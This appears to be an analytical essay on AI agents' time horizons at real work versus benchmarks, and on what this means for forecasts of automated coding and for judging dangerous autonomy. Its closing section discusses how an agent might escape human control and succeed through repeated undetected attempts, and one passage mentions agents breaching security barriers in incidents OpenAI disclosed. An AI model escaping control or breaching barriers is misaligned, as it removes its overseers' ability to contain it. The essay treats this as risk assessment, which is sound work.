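Google published its figures when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for real-world coding, office work and cyber defence. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared Google's and OpenAI's data with what benchmarks would lead us to expect. He estimated the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and errors in the agents' tools.

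The benchmark estimates in Naam's comparison come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point rise in ECI, so the score can be used to estimate horizons for models METR hasn't measured. Naam found that these estimates were 41 times longer than the real horizon at Google and 33 times longer at OpenAI, which implies estimates of about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI.

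These are extrapolations, and the gap is smaller using a horizon that METR has measured. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the longest on the METR chart he uses. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times the one for Google. The companies' newest models are probably stronger than Mythos Preview, and if so, the ECI estimates are the fairer comparison. But staff may give many of their jobs to cheaper models.

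The gap also depends on using an 80% success rate. We can roughly reconstruct the horizons by treating the two bands in OpenAI's November figures as three-hour and six-hour tasks and drawing a curve through their success rates. The table shows the results for METR's logistic curve and for the Weibull curve that Ord later used.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, logistic curve | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
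| 50% horizon, Weibull curve | 37 minutes | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 80% horizon, logistic curve | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 80% horizon, Weibull curve | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

The October 50% horizon hardly depends on the curve, because it lies inside the two-to-four-hour band. It is about a fifth of the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, a much smaller gap than the ones Naam found at 80%. The success rate at work falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 50% horizon is eight to fourteen times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times in METR's 2025 paper. Unusually many failures on short tasks would have this effect, and vague requests and faulty tools could cause them, since they can ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a long one.

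Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. In the reconstruction, growth at 80% depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. The horizon grew by about a third between March and October on the logistic curve but tripled on the Weibull curve. To settle this, we would need success rates on tasks of a few minutes, close to the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months on the logistic curve and every three and a half to four months on the Weibull curve. METR's benchmark trend since 2023 is a doubling every 131 days (a little over four months), so there is no clear sign at the 50% level that progress on real work is much slower than on the benchmark.

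### Who the human is and who picks the task

Horizons are shorter at work partly because company researchers are faster than METR's baseliners. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a job that takes a researcher there 16 minutes would take a contractor between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Naam pointed out that even a tenfold difference in speed leaves much of the gap in horizons unexplained. Dividing his ratios of 41 and 33 by 10 gives about 4 and 3, and dividing them by 18 gives about 2 for both.

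The correction may not be appropriate, though. METR's comparison was small, and OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so it's unclear whether they refer to an insider. If they assume a skilled outsider who has to learn the system first, they are already similar to METR's times, and Naam's gap needs another explanation.

Epoch AI had anticipated part of this gap in an essay about METR's 2025 paper. The essay gave three reasons why an agent with a one-hour horizon can't do most one-hour jobs: horizons differ between domains, many jobs require more than 50% reliability, and real tasks are hard to separate from their surroundings. In the essay's example, an AI system can write a good email reply within seconds, but it may not know whether the person it is writing for wants the job on offer or what they agreed in an earlier conversation.

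Researchers also choose which jobs to delegate, and they are likely to pick ones they expect an agent to complete. This raises the success rate above what it would be for all their work. As agents improve, researchers may hand over harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may learn which jobs agents do well, which would exaggerate it. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did hand over more ambitious tasks in the first half of 2026. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold.

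Inside OpenAI, the mix of work also shifted towards kinds that agents do well. In January 2026, most of the agents' output, measured in tokens, was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind of work had grown, and OpenAI noted particular increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds with the highest success rates in the November data. If agents succeed on 75% of such tasks and 35% of all others, raising the share of such tasks from 10% to 30% would raise overall success from 39% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. A shift of this size would explain about a third of the increase from 23% to 46%, so it is unlikely to be the only cause.

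### Faults in the task and faults in the tools

Some tasks fail because the request is faulty. A researcher might ask for "the latest results" when there are two sets, or tell an agent to reproduce a result that came from a bug. METR checked that people could do its tasks from the instructions given, but nobody checks each request at work this way. Benchmarks can have faulty tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

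Faulty tasks affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to pass 89% of the others to succeed 80% of the time, but only 56% of them to succeed 50% of the time. If three in ten are impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment therefore makes sense for a comparison with METR's suite. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much.

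The adjustment is less suitable for judging recovery because it removes some of the external surprises, such as broken tools, that an agent might recover from. If an agent's search tool returns an error, the agent may be able to recover by reading the files directly and still finish the job. Raising the success rate to allow for tool errors excuses agents that fail to recover from them. The unadjusted rate is better for an employer who wants to know how agents cope with surprises, and comparing success rates with and without tool errors would be more informative still.

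An ambiguous request can also be an unexpected obstacle, provided the agent can find out what the person meant. For example, an agent may discover halfway through a task that there are two sets of results, and have to work out or ask which one the researcher wanted. If OpenAI counts the researcher's answer as an intervention, an agent that sensibly asks can't succeed unaided, while one that guesses correctly can.

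An unsolvable task contains an obstacle that no agent can overcome within the rules. The best an agent can do is recognise this early, explain why and stop. If that counts as a failure, the agent gets the same score as one that spends hours on the task or invents a result. Removing unsolvable tasks is therefore fair even in a measure of recovery, though researchers could usefully record how agents respond to them.

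The speed of insiders changes the number of human minutes attached to a task, and people's choice of what to delegate changes which tasks appear in the records. Neither is an obstacle. Missing context becomes an obstacle only when the agent's plan relies on an assumption that turns out to be false, such as that a colleague's dataset is complete.

Goals that change during a project are another external surprise. Lee points out that people at work often have to adjust their goals and may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. A classifier could count an agent that met the original request as unsuccessful because it missed a later change. To estimate how much of Naam's gap comes from obstacles, OpenAI or Google would have to label the surprises in each session and compare similar tasks with and without them.

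### Signs of recovery at work

Records of agents at work also contain some evidence that they handle obstacles well. OpenAI's staff report that coding agents are excellent at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with stuck experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI doesn't know of the questions moving to another channel where people answer them.

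This evidence is indirect. Fewer researchers may need help because the infrastructure has improved. Also, a researcher who asks an agent about a failed experiment has already noticed the problem, so the agent only has to find the cause and fix it. Hu and colleagues found that agents were poor at noticing silent errors they had inherited.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. We can't infer how often this works from a single case chosen by the developer, or from Anthropic's main statistic, which is that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.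 The figure measures a share of the company's work and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, whereas OpenAI reports the success rate of tasks that people chose to delegate.

Agents can speed up research considerably even if they often fail to recover, because a researcher who can easily discard failed attempts doesn't need each agent to repair its own mistakes. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. If four agents attempted the same task independently, each with a 46% chance of success, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. The real figure would be lower because agents tend to fail the same tasks every time in METR's repeated runs. Someone would also have to find out which attempt worked.

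For this reason, METR's November assessment of Anthropic doesn't contradict Naam's short horizons. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as confirmation that AI is already speeding up its own development. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the faster progress. We can't tell from either reading how often an agent gets past an obstacle alone, since people may be stepping in when agents get stuck.

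In incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, agents got past barriers that nobody had planned for them to meet. This counts against the view that agents only follow routine, although breaking through a security barrier isn't recovery within the rules of a task.

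## Forecasts of autonomy and how they allow for messiness

Most forecasts of when AI systems will carry out long projects unaided start from the trend in time horizons on tidy tasks, so forecasters have to make an assumption about how obstacles affect that trend. Obstacles might shorten horizons by a fixed factor, slow their growth, or cause a share of failures that persists even as horizons lengthen. Forecast dates can differ by years depending on which of these effects forecasters assume.

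### Three ways obstacles could change a forecast

Suppose horizons on tidy tasks double every 3.6 months, midway between METR's figures of 89 and 131 days. If obstacles divide every horizon by a constant *k*, messy work reaches any milestone later than tidy work by

$$3.6 \times \log_2 k \ \text{months}$$

A tenfold gap delays a milestone by 12 months, and a 40-fold gap, about what Naam found at Google, delays it by 19. A forecaster can therefore accept that agents are far worse at real work than on benchmarks and still expect a milestone less than two years after the benchmark date.

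Slower growth on messy work would throw forecasts off more, because the gap would keep widening. If horizons on messy work take twice as long to double, the gap grows by a factor of about 3.2 each year, so a tenfold gap becomes a hundredfold gap after two years. Slower growth is plausible because, according to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Thomas Kwa guessed in 2025 that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that companies can train on, and every seven months on more realistic ones.

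Some failures, such as those caused by a vague request or a missing permission, may not depend on length at all. If such problems ruin 30% of tasks, Ord's half-life model becomes

$$p = 0.7 \cdot 2^{-T/h}$$

where *T* is the length of the task and *h* is the half-life for all other failures. Success can't exceed 70% however large *h* becomes, so the agent never has an 80% horizon. Its 50% horizon is about 0.49*h* and doubles whenever *h* does, so a chart of 50% horizons would show nothing wrong.

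The table starts from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on tidy tasks and assumes that the 50% horizon on messy work is now a tenth of that. It shows how long each horizon would take to reach a working month of 167 hours. Except in the last row, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Assumption | 50% horizon reaches a month | 80% horizon reaches a month |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy tasks | 14 months | 22 months |
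| Messy work, constant discount | 26 months | 34 months |
| Messy work, growth half as fast | 51 months | 68 months |
| Messy work, 30% of tasks fail at any length | 26 months | never |

Which assumption is right depends largely on how recovery improves. In the obstacle model, better recovery lengthens horizons on tidy and messy work by the same factor, so the discount stays constant. If agents only run into fewer of their usual obstacles, the gap between the two horizons grows. For example, Agent B has a horizon of 3.5 hours on tidy tasks and 35 minutes on messy ones, which add two surprises per hour. Halving its usual obstacles would double the tidy horizon but raise the messy one only to 38 minutes, widening the gap from a factor of 6 to 11.

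Length-independent failures come from obstacles that occur once per task instead of once per hour. Suppose 40% of requests contain a false assumption and the agent recovers from a quarter of them, which leaves the 30% failure rate in the formula. To have an 80% horizon, this agent must recover from more than half of the false assumptions, however good it gets at long chains of routine steps.

### Data that would tell the cases apart

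To tell whether messiness shortens time horizons by a constant factor or slows their growth, researchers would need success rates on messy tasks of many lengths, over several generations of models, with human times from comparable people throughout. On a logarithmic chart, the horizons for messy and tidy tasks would form parallel lines if the factor were constant and diverging lines if growth were slower on messy tasks. The divergence would take a while to show, because growth at half the speed widens the gap by a factor of only 1.8 in six months, and METR's horizons have typically had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. Models have improved at similar rates on METR's messier and tidier tasks, which favours a constant factor, but none of those tasks was very messy.

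Researchers would have to look at very short tasks to find failures that don't depend on length. If agents fail 30% of messy five-minute jobs and nearly as many one-minute jobs, length isn't the cause. A success-rate ceiling as low as 70% is implausible on METR's own suite, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a 94% success rate on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour.

Real work may be different. OpenAI's October success rates were 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, the rates fit a curve with a ceiling of 60% and a half-life of 7.6 hours. With that ceiling, OpenAI's agents would have no 80% horizon. The logistic curve through the same two points gives an 80% horizon of 17 minutes. Two points aren't enough to determine which curve is right. The same calculation for March gives a ceiling of 41%, so if there is a ceiling,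 it isn't fixed. The rise to 60% would mean that, in seven months, agents or the people who instruct them removed about a third of the failures that don't depend on task length.

Researchers would also have to check that the short tasks agents fail can be completed, because broken tasks limit scores however capable the agents are. Kwa pointed out that if broken tasks capped scores on a benchmark at 98%, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

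METR's logistic curve approaches 100% on short tasks, so it can't show a ceiling on success below that. Failures on easy tasks instead flatten the curve, which widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forecasting post, noticed that the 50% horizon had jumped with Claude Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon stayed on its earlier trend. Failures unrelated to task length could produce that pattern, but so could noise in the 50% estimates, as some METR staff suspected.

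### METR's extrapolation to a month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their 2025 trend to estimate when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If growth continued at the faster rate of 2024 and 2025, they gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that horizon by the end of 2027.

Newer measurements are closer to the faster trend. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would grow to a month in spring 2027. The interval around that measurement is 5 to 66 hours, so the date could fall anywhere from July 2026 to August 2027. All these dates are for tasks like METR's.

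The 80% interval in the 2025 paper covers the limited number of tasks and models, variation between runs, noise in human times and choices in fitting the curve. It leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between the tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues thought caused most of their uncertainty. They wrote that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A constant tenfold overestimate would delay the forecast by 23 months at a doubling time of seven months, but this calculation doesn't account for slower growth on messy work or for failures that don't depend on task length.

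METR chose a one-month horizon for its forecast partly because new employees finish much of their onboarding in about that time. An agent with that horizon might then be able to pick up context as an employee does. But a new employee spends the month asking colleagues questions, finding out which documents are out of date and having mistakes corrected, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. An agent could complete a month-long task from a specification without having learned to do any of this.

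Kwa later called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". He wrote that most month-long projects need collaboration, and that METR's task distribution is defined so loosely that there is more than one reasonable way to extend it. He also warned against converting horizons directly into estimates of automation. Some jobs are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. An agent that needs half as many interventions may also fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer.

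Kwa still defends the long-run growth rate and the extrapolation to month-long tasks. His best argument is that METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in the task times hardly change the slope of the trend. The 2025 forecast was also conditional on the results generalising to real software work, and readers who quote its date without that condition are assuming that obstacles make no difference.

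### The horizon an automated coder would need

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, AI systems automate coding and then AI research within a few years. One of the methods behind its dates was to estimate when AI systems would max out RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks, and then add time for each gap between that benchmark and real work, such as large codebases, several projects at once and the lack of outside feedback. This is more careful than ignoring the gaps, but it assumes that agents eventually close all of them.

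The AI Futures Project's later model forecasts when AI will become an automated coder, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using it. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. He also moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

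Few programming assignments take a year, so requiring a horizon that long means requiring extra ability on tidy tasks to make up for whatever those tasks leave out. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the update's rate of roughly one doubling every four months. The requirement is a judgement, because nobody has observed an automated coder's horizon.

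Kokotajlo's date is earlier than steady doubling would give. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or nine doublings away, so an agent would get there in early 2029 if each doubling took four months. The AI Futures model reaches the milestone sooner partly because it allows each doubling to take less time than the one before. Nine doublings take 36 months at a constant pace, 25 if each takes 10% less time than the last, and 54 if each takes 10% more. Kwa noted that changing the model's parameter for this speedup can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

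The argument that horizon growth will speed up is that an AI system that could do everything people can do would have no limit on task length, so its horizon would be infinite. Better recovery could cause this speed-up. In the obstacle model, an agent that goes from overcoming 90% of obstacles to 95% doubles its horizon, and it needs only another 2.5 points to double it again. If recovery improved by the same number of points every year, horizon growth would therefore accelerate. But this applies only to the obstacles on which the agent improves. Failures that are equally likely on short and long tasks would still limit its success on messy work, even if its horizon on tidy tasks became infinite.

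Others doubt that such long horizons mean much. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author expected horizons to stop being very meaningful beyond one month at 80% reliability, and didn't expect good benchmarks for measuring them. According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project had called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. But its forecasters came to share some of these doubts, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

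### From horizons to speed-ups

The August update therefore gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In its simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

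Uplift accounts for obstacles better than a time horizon does, because an engineer loses time rescuing an agent that gets stuck on a vague request, and this lowers the uplift. But nobody knows the current uplift well. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the forecast date for the automated coder to about May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to 2030.

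The growth rate could also change if some obstacles outlast the others. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought "epistemics and alignment" might become the bottleneck. If agents' technical skill grew faster than people's ability to trust their work, uplift would slow. He put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%, partly to allow for unknown factors of this kind.

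The project's newest forecast expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all considered it likely that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff and do better than the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

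METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. The simple extrapolations they list extend trends in measures such as research judgement, self-reported uplift and the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation. None of them uses time horizons, and most give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

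Dropping the time horizon from a forecast doesn't remove the problem of messiness. The strongest point in the forecast's favour is that the work AI sped up at Anthropic was real research, with its dead ends and broken tools. But METR measured the result mainly through benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR added that it could also be underestimating future progress, if automating more research tasks speeds up research further.

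People also still handle many of the obstacles. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting staff, not through fully autonomous contributions, according to a passage of METR's report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Extrapolating from assisted work to a company without human researchers assumes that agents will learn to handle whatever the staff now handle for them. They may well, and METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more, but we can't infer from a trend in assisted work when agents will manage without that help.

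In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The forecasters' track record does not clearly support either side. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. One sceptic objected that uplift, which is closer to real work than most of the graded measures, was only 17% of the predicted level. The project replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken its prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful in messy conditions, but they may be paying for help with tasks they supervise closely.

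### What the sceptics get right

Soon after METR's 2025 paper came out, one sceptic calculated that a more realistic standard would delay its forecast by more than three years. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% divides the time horizon by about five, and comparing agents with people who know the code divides it by about another ten. Making up the combined factor of 50 takes 5.6 doublings, at seven months each.

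At 3.6 months per doubling, the same factor adds only 20 months. The sceptic then suggested at least ten years for AI at human level across a broad range of work, but the extra years for messy tasks and other domains were based on judgement, and the factor of ten may already include some of the messiness. The sceptic's better argument was that AI may improve more slowly at some kinds of work than at others, as wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than transistors, and a fast trend in software can't rule this out.

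Naam argues from company records instead. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100. He also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete 30- to 40-hour tasks on their own, whereas Naam's 80% horizon at OpenAI is 16 minutes.

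Naam acknowledges that even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings, or two years at the current rate. His case for much later dates therefore depends on his claim that real-world horizons are growing more slowly. OpenAI's records don't establish this. They are also compatible with a ceiling on success, which would support Naam's doubts about unattended work even if growth weren't slower.

The best reply to Naam is that AI systems with short time horizons at work could still speed up research as long as people discard their failures. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts rely on that kind of speed-up. Naam's best answer is that these forecasts end in full automation, and an AI system that has replaced all of a company's researchers can't depend on them to notice a false assumption. A forecast of full automation therefore needs evidence about unaided work at some point.

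### Judging dangerous autonomy

Kwa and colleagues proposed the horizon partly to help judge risks such as AI systems developing weapons autonomously or copying themselves and escaping human control. They couldn't rule out that an agent with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability, might be capable of catastrophic harm. But METR's tasks test little of what an agent would have to do to survive outside its developer's control, such as obtaining money and computing power, dealing with people who might become suspicious, and continuing when a provider closes its account. A long horizon on these tidy tasks could therefore overstate the danger.

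An average can also understate the danger. If an agent can try repeatedly and only needs to succeed once, a low success rate may be enough. With *n* independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Under a constant hazard, an agent has a 10% chance on tasks 3.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. With the falling Weibull curve that Ord later used (*k* = 0.6), those tasks are 7.4 times as long. An agent with a two-hour horizon could therefore have a good chance of completing a harmful task of 7 to 15 hours at least once if it can make 20 attempts.

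Attempts often aren't independent. If the same obstacle stops the agent every time, further attempts don't help. A 10% average success rate might mean that the agent always succeeds against one target in ten and never against the others, in which case 20 attempts on a randomly chosen target still have only a 10% chance of success. If half of the targets are impossible and the agent has a 20% chance per attempt against the rest, the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 49%. Repeated runs in METR's data often agree, which suggests that calculations assuming independence will usually overestimate the chance of success against a single target. This limits an agent less if it can attack many different targets.

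A failed attempt can also end the whole effort, for example by alerting the people who run the system. If each failure has a 25% chance of doing this, the chance of succeeding within 20 attempts falls from 88% to 31%. If every failure ends the effort, it falls to 10%. Even when the agent can continue, it may face an external surprise on the next attempt because the defenders have changed a password or closed a route.

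An agent that can return to a clean start can try again instead of recovering, for example when it searches for a software flaw on a private copy of a program. Repeated attempts help much less when the agent has to stay undetected for weeks, because it must deal with the consequences of its mistakes. To judge the risk from repeated attempts, evaluators need to measure success rates well below 50% and how often separate attempts fail for the same reason. To judge the risk from long undetected operation, they need to measure how often the agent gets past a surprise without being detected.
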